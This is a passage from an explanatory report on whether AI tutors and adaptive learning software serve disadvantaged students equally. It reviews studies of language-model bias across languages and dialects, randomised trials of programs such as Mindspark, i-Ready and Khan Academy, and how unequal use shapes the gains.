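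When asked to pick the misconception behind a wrong answer from four options, GPT-4o was right at least 94% of the time in every language, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand the maths. The problem appeared in conversation. In Czech, for example, the dialogues kept switching between formal and informal speech.

Some of the drop may have causes other than the tutor. The simulated student may also have been weak in Telugu, and Gupta and colleagues warn that machine translation could explain part of the differences from English. Gemini's much better result in Czech suggests that the choice of model also matters.

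Many languages have no comparable figures. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) covers ten African languages, but it uses English to teach them to beginners, so it doesn't show how well a child who speaks one of them could learn maths in that language.

Language models can be less accurate when a question is written in some dialects of English. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, rewrote exam questions in African American English and gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 82% to 75% in science and maths, and from 80% to 69% in the humanities. On logic puzzles, it fell by only 2 percentage points. All seven models also wrote explanations that were easier to read when the question was in African American English.

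Suitable adaptation can't explain the drop in accuracy, because a tutor that is wrong more often gives worse help. But converting the questions into dialect may have changed the meaning of some. Another language model did the conversion, and when the researchers converted the questions back, they estimated the equivalence in meaning at 93.7%. Also, few students would phrase a whole exam question in dialect.

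### Do invented students resemble real ones?

A language-model tutor in real use may never receive a label such as "low-income". When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. GPT-5 mini's gaps in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also shrank when the only clue was a name. But the smallest Llama model had shown hardly any bias with explicit labels, and its bias reached 0.21 when names suggested both gender and ethnicity.

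A student's work can also contain clues to their background. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* compared how eight models graded the same sums with references to cheaper or more expensive shops and hobbies. Five gave both versions the same marks, though some models gave full marks despite errors, which would hide any bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the work with the cheaper references 10 points lower.

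Simulated students may also behave differently from real ones. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) found that simulated students tended to give short, direct answers or decline to answer, while human students tried to piece a response together. A tutor that habitually gives away the answer might do more harm to a real student who has partly worked it out.

*Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used invented messages to test a real product, the maths tutor LiveHint AI. Carnegie Learning, which makes LiveHint AI and MATHia, describes the results in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). When the tutor ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was more likely than with other models to switch to Spanish if a student wrote "I am Spanish", and to use simpler language and add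 explanations if a message contained typos or slang.

Rosa could find a reply in Spanish a relief, or an unwelcome surprise if she has learned all her maths in English. The company suggests letting students choose the language. Simplifying a reply because of typos is riskier, since a student who types carelessly on a phone may still understand the maths.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes a more realistic method, in which auditors collect messages that users might really send, convert them into several dialects and send them repeatedly to the product itself. Auditors would find out how the replies differ but not how much students learn from them.

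### Have newer models narrowed the differences?

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared the feedback that older and newer models gave on 600 student essays. The instructions said the essay was by John from an all-boys school in one version and by Emily from an all-girls school in another. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the lists for the two versions.

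The effect size was 1.19 standard deviations for Llama 3 8B, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 0.20 for the newer GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed no effect. This is encouraging, but the distance measures only how much the feedback changed, and the two versions differed in school type as well as gender.

Du and colleagues tested indirect clues by leaving out the writer's gender and swapping words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations in all six models, and GPT-5 mini did barely better than GPT-4o mini. Changing female words to male ones had no significant effect. This test used different essays from the one that stated the writer's gender, so the difference in results may partly reflect the essays' content. Still, it suggests that developers have had more success reducing bias from explicit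 labels than from indirect clues.

Zhao and colleagues found no clear link between a model's ability and its fairness. GPT-5 mini had one of the largest language gaps, while the weakest of the five models had the fewest gaps above 0.1 when the instructions stated the student's identity.

GPT-5 mini dates from 2025, and none of these experiments tested the much stronger models that the leading companies now offer. The evidence on languages and dialects comes from even older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. A current model might tutor well in Telugu, but nobody can infer that from its results in English.

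## Who gains most in trials of adaptive learning?

Unequal predictions and explanations matter mainly if they lead to unequal learning, which researchers can detect only by testing students. Dumont and Ready (2023), in *On the promise of personalized learning for educational equity*, call the potential to improve equity a central justification for personalised learning. Several trials suggest that low-scoring students gain the most, though the evidence is often limited. There is much less evidence on students who are poor, disabled or still learning the language of instruction.

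### What a trial has to do

A benefit gap is a difference between two differences. For groups $a$ and $b$, it is

$$G = (T_a - C_a) - (T_b - C_b)$$

where $T$ is the average final score of the group's members who used the system and $C$ is the average for those who did not. In the earlier example of a district that introduced a program in half its schools, $G$ was 1 point in favour of the poorer students.

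This calculation is reliable only if use of the system is assigned at random. If teachers choose who uses it, they may pick students who were about to improve anyway, and may do so more often in one group than in another. The final test should also be independent of the software, because a program's own measure of progress includes any errors the program makes in assessing students and favours those who have practised its type of question.

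The trial must also be large enough to compare the groups. If half of each group uses the system, the typical random error in $G$ is

$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{4}{n_a}+\frac{4}{n_b}}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of students in the groups and scores are in standard deviations (SD). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, researchers need one about 2.8 times as large as this error. A trial with 1,000 students can reliably detect an average effect of 0.18 SD. But if the students fall into two groups of 500, the benefit gap has to be 0.35 SD, and if one group has only 100 members, it has to be 0.59 SD. Taking account of earlier test scores typically lowers these figures, by about 30% if earlier scores explain half the variation in final ones.

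Because such comparisons are demanding, researchers often report a separate effect for each group and note which are statistically significant. This can be misleading. If a program raises scores by 0.20 SD in one group and 0.15 SD in another, each with a standard error of 0.09, only the first effect is significant, but the difference of 0.05 SD could easily be due to chance.

### Exercises at the right level in India

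One of the clearest tests of personalisation is a trial in Rajasthan, a mostly rural Indian state. In *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, de Barros and Ganimian (2021) randomly assigned 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 to two versions of a maths program called Mindspark. Both versions began with a diagnostic test. One then gave students exercises at the level the test indicated, even if this was several grades below their own. The other gave them only exercises for their grade. Since everyone used the same software, the trial separated the effect of matching exercises to a student's level from the effect of having the program.

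Most students needed easier work. The average sixth-grader was two grades behind in maths, and some sixth-graders were at second-grade level.

After about nine months, the students took a 35-question test unconnected to the software. Those with matched exercises scored 0.05 SD higher on average, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.13). Among students who had started in the lowest quarter of their grade, the difference was 0.22 SD, enough to move a student from about the 12th percentile to the 18th. Together, these results imply that the other three-quarters gained practically nothing from the matching.

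The result for the lowest quarter is less certain than it looks. After a correction for the number of comparisons, it was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. When de Barros and Ganimian ranked students by the program's diagnostic test instead of their own, the extra gain for weaker students was not significant even at the 10% level. Also, 29% of the students missed the final test. The rates were similar for students with and without matched exercises (31% and 28%), which makes a serious distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

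However, the low scorers also improved on questions they had not seen before. Matching raised their share of correct answers by 6.8 percentage points on questions that were new in the final test, compared with 2.8 points on repeated questions. The typical student used the program for less than ten minutes a week, so more practice might have produced larger gains.

The 15 schools serve disadvantaged areas, but they are unusual in that they teach in English and admit students by entrance exam. A student in the lowest quarter at such a school may know more maths than a typical student at an ordinary village school. The effect did not differ significantly between girls and boys. The researchers had no data on family income, so they could not compare poorer and richer students.

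### A tutor that learned when to give hints

In India, the developers had decided in advance how to match exercises to students. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2024) instead tested a tutor that learned from children how best to help them. The children, in grades 3 to 5, measured an on-screen box of chocolates and worked out its volume and weight. When they wrote to a friendly monster, it replied with a direct hint, a guiding prompt, general encouragement or a smiley.

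The program chose between these replies by reinforcement learning, which resembles a bandit algorithm but also accounts for how one choice affects later steps. After every ten children, it shifted towards the replies that had led to larger gains between tests before and after the activity.

In the first experiment, 258 children used this tutor, while 68 did the same maths without the monster, the story or any hints. On a test with a maximum of 8 points, children with the tutor improved by 0.84 points on average and the others by 0.44, but the difference was not significant. However, the 41 children who had started with 2 points or fewer improved by 2.02 points with the tutor. Ruan and colleagues then stopped the program from learning further and tried it in a second experiment with 35 children from lower-income areas. The seven low scorers who used the tutor improved by 2.29 points.

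These gains do not by themselves show that the tutor helped. A child with a very low score may have had an unlucky day, and such children tend to do better next time even without tutoring. We therefore need to compare the gains with those of low scorers who did not have the tutor, but there were only about 14 in the first experiment and five in the second. The difference was significant only in the second experiment, and even that result was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The test also left strong students little room to improve, since a child who starts with 7 points can gain only one.

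Even if the benefit is real, the tutor's choice of replies may not explain it. Children with the tutor spent about four times as long on the task. Ruan and colleagues think the extra time is an unlikely cause, because higher-scoring children also spent longer and did not benefit in the same way. But extra time may help children more if they have more to learn. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its statistics justify.

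### Choosing problems for students with a chatbot

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They gave every student the same language-model chatbot as a tutor and randomised only how the practice problems were ordered. Half the students got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty based on the student's solutions, code edits and conversations with the chatbot.

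At the end, students sat a written exam without any digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher. The table shows the effect for different groups:

| Group | Effect of personalised sequence |
|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD |
| Students with some experience | 0.008 SD |
| Schools with lower entrance scores | 0.173 SD |
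| Schools with higher entrance scores | 0.039 SD |

Chung and colleagues conclude that personalised sequences may help narrow gaps between advantaged and disadvantaged students. However, judging from the results for the separate groups, both differences could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 for experience and 0.37 for type of school).

Beginners are also not necessarily under-served. Students rated their own experience, and a first-time programmer may be an excellent student from a rich family. Attending a school with low entrance scores is probably a better sign of disadvantage, but the evidence for that comparison is weaker.

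Beginners may have gained more because they find it harder to direct their own learning. Chung told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know", so they cannot ask a chatbot the right questions. An algorithm can give them a suitable problem without their having to ask. But since everyone had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot helped beginners more or less than others.

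### Studies in which weaker students gained less

An older review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013), suggests the opposite. It combined 26 reports on maths tutoring software in schools, most of which compared the software with ordinary lessons. The average effect was between 0.01 and 0.09 SD, so the software made little difference overall. On average, low achievers learned less with the software than in ordinary lessons.

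How convincing this is depends on the method of averaging. A fixed-effect calculation assumes that the software has the same true effect in every study and that results vary only by chance. A random-effects calculation allows the true effect to vary between studies. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper used both, first with final scores alone and then with effects adjusted for other differences, such as earlier test scores:

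| Data and method | General students | Low achievers | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores, fixed effect | 0.09 | −0.42 | Yes |
| Final scores, random effects | 0.12 | −0.23 | No |
| Adjusted effects, fixed effect | 0.04 | −0.18 | Yes |
| Adjusted effects, random effects | 0.05 | −0.16 | No |

The programs, schools and lengths of use varied so much that a single true effect is implausible, so the random-effects results are more relevant to software in general. Those results are inconclusive. The figures for low achievers come from only two studies of final scores and three of adjusted effects. On final scores, their 95% interval runs from −1.08 to 0.63, so the software could have done them substantial harm or brought substantial benefit.

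The low achievers and the general students were also mostly in different studies. If the studies of low achievers happened to test worse programs, the software would seem to help low achievers less, even if every program helped weak and strong students equally.

Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, combined 18 more narrowly chosen studies, all from American schools. They found a larger average effect of 0.27 SD, and a similar effect for low achievers. Effects were smaller in studies that included rural schools, but this is also a comparison between studies, so it does not prove that rural students gained less than city students using the same program.

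Some individual studies have found that stronger students gain more. In a 2014 study by Wijekumar and colleagues, students with high prior achievement benefited most from an adaptive reading program.

A 2023 algebra software trial by Decker-Woodrow and colleagues had a similar result and also included data on language. The researchers randomly assigned students within each class to one of two games, the algebra puzzle game From Here to There or DragonBox, or to ordinary online problems with either hints and immediate feedback or help only after each assignment. From Here to There raised final scores by about 0.12 SD compared with the delayed help. The benefit was larger for students who began with more knowledge of algebra, and those who began below average probably gained little or nothing. This may be because students have to discover the rules for themselves in the game.

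Students learning English gained about 0.3 SD less than other students from each of the two games. This gap is unexplained, and it is surprising because the games contain little English, while the ordinary problems include written instructions and word problems. The figures are uncertain because about half of the original 3,612 students did not take the final test, mainly because of absences during the pandemic. The programs also adapt much less to the individual than Mindspark does, so the result is more a warning about new teaching methods than about adaptive choices.

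### Poorer, Black and male students using i-Ready

Few trials report results by race or poverty. The best recent figures come from a study without random assignment, *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery* (Darling-Aduana and Capers, 2026). It examines i-Ready, a widely used program that tests students and gives them maths and reading lessons on what they have yet to learn. The data include nearly 28,000 records of students who used i-Ready over two school years in a large district in the south-eastern United States. The study is independent of the company that sells i-Ready, whereas the studies behind the program's official ratings were conducted by or for that company.

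The district gave priority to low-performing schools, so students who used i-Ready started with lower scores and were more often poor. To make the comparison fairer, Darling-Aduana and Capers estimated each student's probability of using i-Ready from their earlier scores, background and school. They gave more weight to students whose use or non-use of the program was unlikely. A student who used it despite a 20% chance of doing so would count five times (1 / 0.2), because she resembles many students who did not use it.

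The outcome was NWEA's MAP Growth test, which is independent of i-Ready. The table shows how much higher users scored than comparable non-users, in SD, with the typical random error in brackets:

| Group | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.02) |
| Poorer students | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.01) |
| Black students | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.05 (0.02) |
| White students | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.05) |
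| Boys | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.05 (0.02) |
| Girls | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| English learners | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Students with an intellectual disability | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.20 (0.07) |

Darling-Aduana and Capers report that the benefits were especially clear for poorer, Black and male students. The estimates for boys are somewhat higher than those for girls, but the differences could be due to chance. The figures for Black and white students are almost identical, but only those for Black students are statistically significant, largely because the study had almost five times as many Black students as white students. The figures for poorer students match the overall average. Their table is therefore better evidence that these groups gained about as much as other students than that they gained more.

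Students with an intellectual disability may be an exception, with gains several times the average. But they made up only about 1% of users, and the analysis covered so many groups that one or two were likely to stand out by chance.

In reading, students assigned more lessons benefited more. But among students with 100 lessons, the estimated benefit for poorer students was about three-quarters of that for others.

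Scores were higher still when a teacher had added at least one lesson to those the program chose. In maths, this was associated with an extra 0.08 SD for the lowest-scoring third of students, but only 0.01 for the highest-scoring third. In reading, the figures were 0.11 and 0.03. A teacher who notices that a student is struggling with fractions may choose a better lesson than the program would. But teachers who assign lessons may also teach better in other ways, and the study can't separate these explanations.

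The weights can't correct for differences missing from the district's records. Only 41% of students used i-Ready in the schools and grades where it was available, and in middle schools, teachers seem to have picked particular students. If they picked students who were willing to work, the program would look more effective than it is. Some schools may also have had other help, such as tutoring, at the same time.

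### Why do the results differ?

Much depends on what the comparison students do. Suppose a student two grades behind would gain 2 points from exercises for her own grade, 6 from exercises at her level and 8 from a teacher working with a small group. A classmate at grade level would gain 6, 6 and 7 points:

| | Grade-level exercises | Matched exercises | Small group with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
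| Student two grades behind | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Student at grade level | 6 | 6 | 7 |

A trial comparing matched exercises with grade-level ones would find a benefit of 4 points for the weaker student and none for the stronger. Comparing matched exercises with the small group instead would show a loss of 2 points for the weaker student and 1 for the stronger. The trial in India resembles the first comparison. Most studies in Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review compared software with ordinary lessons, in which a teacher may have given weaker students extra help.

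Two older findings from India show that the effect of learning software can depend on the teaching students would otherwise get. De Barros and Ganimian cite a 2008 study by Linden, who found that a program lowered students' results in a well-run network of schools in Gujarat. The same software had earlier raised results in schools for disadvantaged children in the same state. Students whose usual teaching is poor have less to lose when software replaces some of it, so an under-served group may gain more from a program even if it suits them no better than anyone else.

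Human support during the program also matters. Gurung, Gao and colleagues, in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied 635 students in grades 5 to 8 who practised maths on IXL, an adaptive program. In the autumn, the students used only the software. In the spring, university students joined as tutors by video twice a week. The tutors regularly checked on students who had scored below the median for their grade, spending about seven or eight minutes with each per session. Students above the median could ask for help and got one to three minutes.

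Growth on the MAP test was 61% higher in the spring. It was also higher among students whom tutors approached than among those who had to ask for help, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). The students furthest below the median seemed to benefit most. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, adding human tutors to the software had no significant average effect on state test scores, but students 1 SD below the mean scored 0.15 SD higher than similar students who used the software alone.

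Neither study assigned students to tutors at random, and more help from a person may benefit weak students whatever software they use. But the results suggest why a program might fail weaker students when they have to work alone. Gurung and colleagues suggest that these students may need motivation and explanations that the software does not provide. This is consistent with the research on online courses that Darling-Aduana and Capers review, where results tend to be negative when an online course replaces face-to-face teaching, especially for students with low earlier scores.

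Programs also differ in whether they can go back to earlier material. The program in India let a sixth-grader who had not mastered third-grade subtraction practise it. Many of the studies in Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review tested algebra software, which may offer little to a student who still has trouble with arithmetic. In the fixed-effect calculation with adjusted effects, the software's average effect was 0.11 SD in basic maths and −0.05 SD in algebra. This difference was no longer distinguishable from chance when the calculation allowed true effects to vary, so it is only weak evidence that covering earlier material matters.

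The final test can detect such gains only if it includes earlier material. De Barros and Ganimian based theirs on an international framework for grade 4, although their students were in grades 6 to 8. This was sensible for students so far behind, but an exam on sixth- to eighth-grade maths might have shown a smaller benefit. By the end of the trial, seventh-graders with matched exercises had moved up from about fourth-grade work to between fifth and sixth grade, but most of their practice was still below the level of their class. By the standard of equal final knowledge, the program had not yet given them what they needed.

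### Do any of these trials test for biased data?

A low-scoring group can gain the most from a program that misjudges its members. For example, exercises chosen by a perfect model might raise low scorers' results by 0.30 SD compared with grade-level exercises, while the slightly worse exercises chosen by a model trained mostly on stronger students might raise those results by only 0.22 SD. If stronger students gained nothing, a trial of the second model would show that the program narrows the gap, but not that low scorers lost 0.08 SD because of the training data.

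The reverse can also happen, as in the earlier example of hints given only in English. A measured benefit gap is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about the data behind the model.

To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers would have to give all students the same program and randomly assign them to models that differ only in the students they were trained on. One model might be trained only on data from city schools, and the other on data from both city and rural schools. If rural students learned more with the second model, the lack of rural data would explain their smaller gains with the first.

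None of these trials did this. In India, the two versions of Mindspark differed in which exercises students could see. In Taipei, the algorithm made its first estimate of each student with a model trained on pilot-study data, but it used the same model for every student with a personalised sequence. The i-Ready study compared students who used the program with students who did not.

In their second experiment, Ruan and colleagues took a tutor that had learned from children in richer areas and tried it in poorer ones, where low scorers still seemed to benefit. This is mildly reassuring, but only 17 children used the tutor, and the researchers did not test a version trained on children from poorer areas, which might have helped these children more.

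A trial would need about 4,900 students from a single group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.08 SD in that group, or about half as many if earlier scores explained half the variation in final scores. That is several times the size of the whole trial in India.

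## How much of the difference comes from unequal use?

Under-served students may also gain less because they use the software less, even if its data are unbiased and its estimates are equally good for everyone. Suppose each hour of practice raises any student's score by 0.005 SD. If richer students practise for 18 hours a year, they gain 0.09 SD, while poorer students who practise for 6 hours gain 0.03 SD. The gap of 0.06 SD comes entirely from the difference in use.

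### The "5 percent problem"

Laurence Holt, an adviser at the XQ Institute, an American education organisation, drew attention to low use in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). He looked at studies of four maths programs, which reported gains of 0.14 SD for IXL, 0.20 for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.26 for Khan Academy. These figures apply only to students who used the programs as recommended. For Khan Academy, that meant at least 30 minutes a week, which only 4.7% of students in the 99 districts studied did. Holt argues that the other 95% gained little, if anything.

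Holt says the share was similarly low for the other programs, but it can be much higher. *The Practice Problem* (Korbey, 2025) describes an internal study by the company behind i-Ready in which about 60% of students in the early grades and 40% in middle school practised for the recommended time.

Unequal use could explain a gap between rich and poor students in some places but not in others, because the heaviest users are not always the better-off students. In Washington, DC, students who used the maths platform Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

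Use also depends on teachers and schools, not just on a student's motivation. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox in which the practices of teachers and schools explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences did. Low use is not always a disadvantage. According to Korbey, the students who are furthest behind often miss time on the software because a teacher is working with them in a small group.

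### What happens when an evaluation leaves out low users

Suppose 100 students get a maths program and only five use it as recommended. These five are unusually keen and would have improved a lot without it:

| Students | Number | Gain with the program | Gain without it | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used it as recommended | 5 | 16 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Used it less | 95 | 10 points | 9.8 points | 0.2 points |

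An evaluation that compares the five keen students with the rest will report a benefit of 6 points (16 − 10), but the program raised the keen students' scores by 3 points and the average student's by only 0.34. If half of the 100 students are poor but only one of the keen five is, the average effect is 0.42 points for the richer students and 0.26 for the poorer ones, a gap that the 6-point figure doesn't show.

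Khan Academy's own researchers recognise the problem. Grimaldi lists evidence for the platform in *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains* and classes the 2022 study of recommended use as correlational.

Research on Zearn shows how much the study method can affect the result. Zearn's own studies compared students who met its usage targets with similar students who had access but did not meet them, and found differences of 0.27 to 0.40 SD. In *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, Pane, Doss and colleagues instead randomly assigned 64 Texas schools to use Zearn or carry on as before, and counted students in the Zearn schools however little they used it. After two years, those students scored 0.07 SD higher on the state test, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was also tougher, because the other schools used rival programs such as i-Ready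 and IXL.

In the same trial, weaker and stronger students spent similar amounts of time on Zearn, but the weaker ones completed fewer lessons at or above their grade level. Even so, they showed no sign of gaining less. The estimated effect was 0.10 SD for students who started below grade level, compared with 0.07 SD for all students. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.18 SD between these groups, so it can't rule out a moderate gap in either direction.

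A randomised trial can give different estimates for students assigned to a program and for those who take part for a full year. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools in which students below grade level used Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during compulsory remedial sessions. Students assigned to the program gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, and 0.08 SD more in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls 0.14 the more important number.

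The lower figure is an estimate of the average gain a school can expect if it assigns students to the program, and the higher figure is an estimate of what a student can expect to gain from attending all year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated the higher figure by scaling up the average effect rather than dropping the students who left. For example, if 57% of students took part and the others gained nothing, an average of 0.08 SD would mean 0.14 SD for those who took part. Dropping the students who left would have made the program look less effective, because students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and they included some of those the program had helped most.

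### What 200,000 students gained from ordinary use

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest study of everyday use. It followed more than 200,000 American students over three years in districts that had licensed a Khan Academy program. Because keen students practise more, the analysis had to separate the effect of practice from that of keenness.

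Yamkovenko, in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, explains how they did so. Instead of a student's own practice time, they used the average for her classmates:

$$\bar{u}_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the practice time of student $j$, and the sum covers everyone in a class of $n$ except student $i$. In a class of 30, Rosa's figure is the average practice time of the other 29 students, so her own keenness does not affect it. The researchers also compared each student and each teacher with themselves in other years, which removes differences between people that stay the same over time.

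The average gain was small. In a class that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scores rose by 0.031 SD compared with no practice. Gains grew in proportion to practice time, so the projected gain for the recommended 30 minutes a week is 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD in the 2022 study. This suggests that much of the earlier figure reflected who the heavy users were.

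The study did not randomise practice time, so a teacher who increased it may also have improved her lessons in other ways that year. The researchers found no link between changes in maths practice and reading scores, which makes a general improvement in teaching less likely. Some of the researchers work for Khan Academy. The code is public but the student data are proprietary, according to the *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025).

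Higher-achieving students benefited most, partly because they practised for longer and partly because they got through more skills. An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose every skill a student masters adds 0.003 SD to her score:

| | Hours of practice | Skills mastered per hour | Skills mastered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0.048 SD |
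| Weaker student | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.015 SD |
| Weaker student with equal time | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.024 SD |

If both students spent equal time, the gap would shrink from 0.033 SD to 0.024 SD, a reduction of only about a quarter. The rest of the gap comes from the weaker student's slower progress.

How much of the difference comes from unequal use is unknown, but slower progress seems to play a part. Oreopoulos and Low, citing the same study, note that weaker students appear to gain less from each hour. Emma Brunskill, who co-wrote the study, says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* that stronger and weaker students benefited more equally when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of time. She recommends that teachers focus on progress rather than minutes.

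This result does not rule out bias in the software, because the software determines when a student has mastered a skill and what she practises next. If it gave Rosa unsuitable exercises, she would master fewer skills per hour, but her gain per skill might still be normal. The harm would then appear only as slow progress. The comparison is also between high and low scorers, so it does not show whether poorer students gained less than richer students with the same scores.

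### When the software itself drives students away

Bias can itself lead to unequal use, because a student may stop practising if the program suits her badly. Marple, Jaquet and colleagues (2019) observed six classes in Silicon Valley for *Khan Academy in 7th Grade Math Classes* and saw how this can happen. Students lost points for using hints or watching videos during an exercise set, and had to repeat the set if they scored below 70%, so most guessed instead of asking for help.

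One boy divided two fractions correctly and entered 2/18, but the program told him to try again because he had not simplified the answer to 1/9. He put off asking for a hint because he didn't want to lose points. When he did ask, he needed three hints to reach the last step and lost all the points for the problem. He then got the next two problems wrong by trying to simplify fractions that were already in their simplest form. From his record, he would seem to have trouble with fractions in general, but he had misunderstood only one rule. Once an observer explained it, he solved the next problems correctly.

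Vocabulary was another obstacle. In almost every class, at least one student got stuck on a word. Holt describes a student, observed by Marple, who had to "isolate the variable" in an equation. She didn't understand the question, so she clicked on each answer in turn. She couldn't look up "isolate" in the program.

Among one teacher's students, the eight who did not meet the state's maths standard used Khan Academy for an average of 271 minutes over the year, while the nine who exceeded it averaged 780 minutes. Marple and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from so few students, and the pattern was much weaker among students of the only other teacher with enough data. Their classroom notes date from 2017 and 2018, and Khan Academy's staff said they were already working on improvements.

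Teachers and observers at other schools have described similar problems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Equity in EdTech Workshop*, a set of discussion cards, quotes a teacher who complained that a program did not identify students' level well and gave them material "beyond their capability". An observer at the same school saw a student struggle to read many of the questions and become disheartened, because the program could not always read them aloud. A teacher at another school said an English program frustrated students by requiring so much extra practice after each mistake. The cards contain selected quotations, with no counts or test results, so they show that these problems exist but not how common they are or whether they affect some groups more.

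Students can also spend more time on software because it doesn't suit them. Korbey interviewed a mother in Minnesota whose two children did their maths homework on IXL, where wrong answers led to more questions. Her daughter, a good student, finished quickly, but her son, who has dyslexia, often took hours. His extra time on the software was not evidence that it served him better than his sister.

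Low use can then make the software worse. A student who gives up after a few exercises gives the software few answers for estimating what she knows, and developers may drop her from the training data, as they did with the least active students in the Eedi dataset. The next version will be no better suited to students like her, so they may give up just as early.

Comparing only students who practised for the same number of hours is a common way to test a program for bias, but it can hide bias that reduces practice. Suppose English learners practise for 6 hours instead of 18 because the questions are too wordy, but each hour helps them as much as it helps anyone else. The gap disappears after the adjustment, and the researcher concludes that the software is fair, even though simpler wording might have tripled the English learners' practice and their gains.

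### Giving everyone the same time

One way to test how much use matters is to make sure everyone practises. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial of this approach at government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, but a randomly chosen group also got a staff member to run two supervised sessions a week. Students in these schools used it for an average of 47 minutes a week, compared with 7 minutes in the others, and scored about 0.44 SD higher in maths.

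The third of students with the lowest starting scores gained 0.38 SD, the middle third 0.41 and the top third 0.52. These differences could be due to chance. The weaker students clearly benefited when they had time to practise, so any misfit between the software and their needs did not stop them from learning. But if the difference between the top and bottom thirds is real, supervised practice left stronger students further ahead.

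The trial changed more than practice time. The supervisors also chose content and spent about six weeks on bridging courses to fill gaps in students' earlier knowledge. More than 40% of enrolled students did not take the final test, which adds to the uncertainty.

In Tennessee, where the sessions were compulsory, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear evidence that some groups of students benefited more than others, but they could rule out only large differences. Even with equal time, students often didn't use the available help. In the second year, the typical student wrote to the AI tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

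### What data would separate the causes?

An experiment would have to change practice time and the software separately. Suppose poorer students gain 0.06 SD less from a program than richer students do. The table shows what would happen to this gap under three possible causes, if each were the only one:

| Cause of the gap | Gap if everyone gets equal time | Gap if the software suits poorer students better |
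|---|---|---|
| Poorer students lack time or a computer | None | 0.06 SD |
| Poorer students learn less from each hour | 0.06 SD | None |
| Unsuitable exercises make poorer students give up early | None | None, because they practise more |

In the third case, poorer students would learn as much per hour from the exercises as anyone else if they kept going. Equal time would close the gap in both the first and third cases, so a trial of supervised sessions would not show whether the cause was a shortage of computers or software that puts students off. Researchers would also need to test the improved software while letting students decide how much to practise. Since real gaps may have several causes, the best design would randomly assign students to get more time, better software, both or neither.

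"Better software" would also need a precise definition. Changing only the model's training data would test the effect of biased data, while adding a glossary or removing the penalty for hints would test the effect of the exercises' design.

Existing records could provide clues that are easier to get. If Rosa often logs off after a wordy question but rarely after a short one of equal difficulty, the wording is probably part of the problem. If her sessions always end with the school bell and she never logs in at home, the timetable or the lack of a computer is a more likely cause. Researchers would also need to know which students were working with a teacher at the time, and to have independent test scores for everyone with access, including those who never logged in.

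## What can be done to close the gap, and what does it cost?

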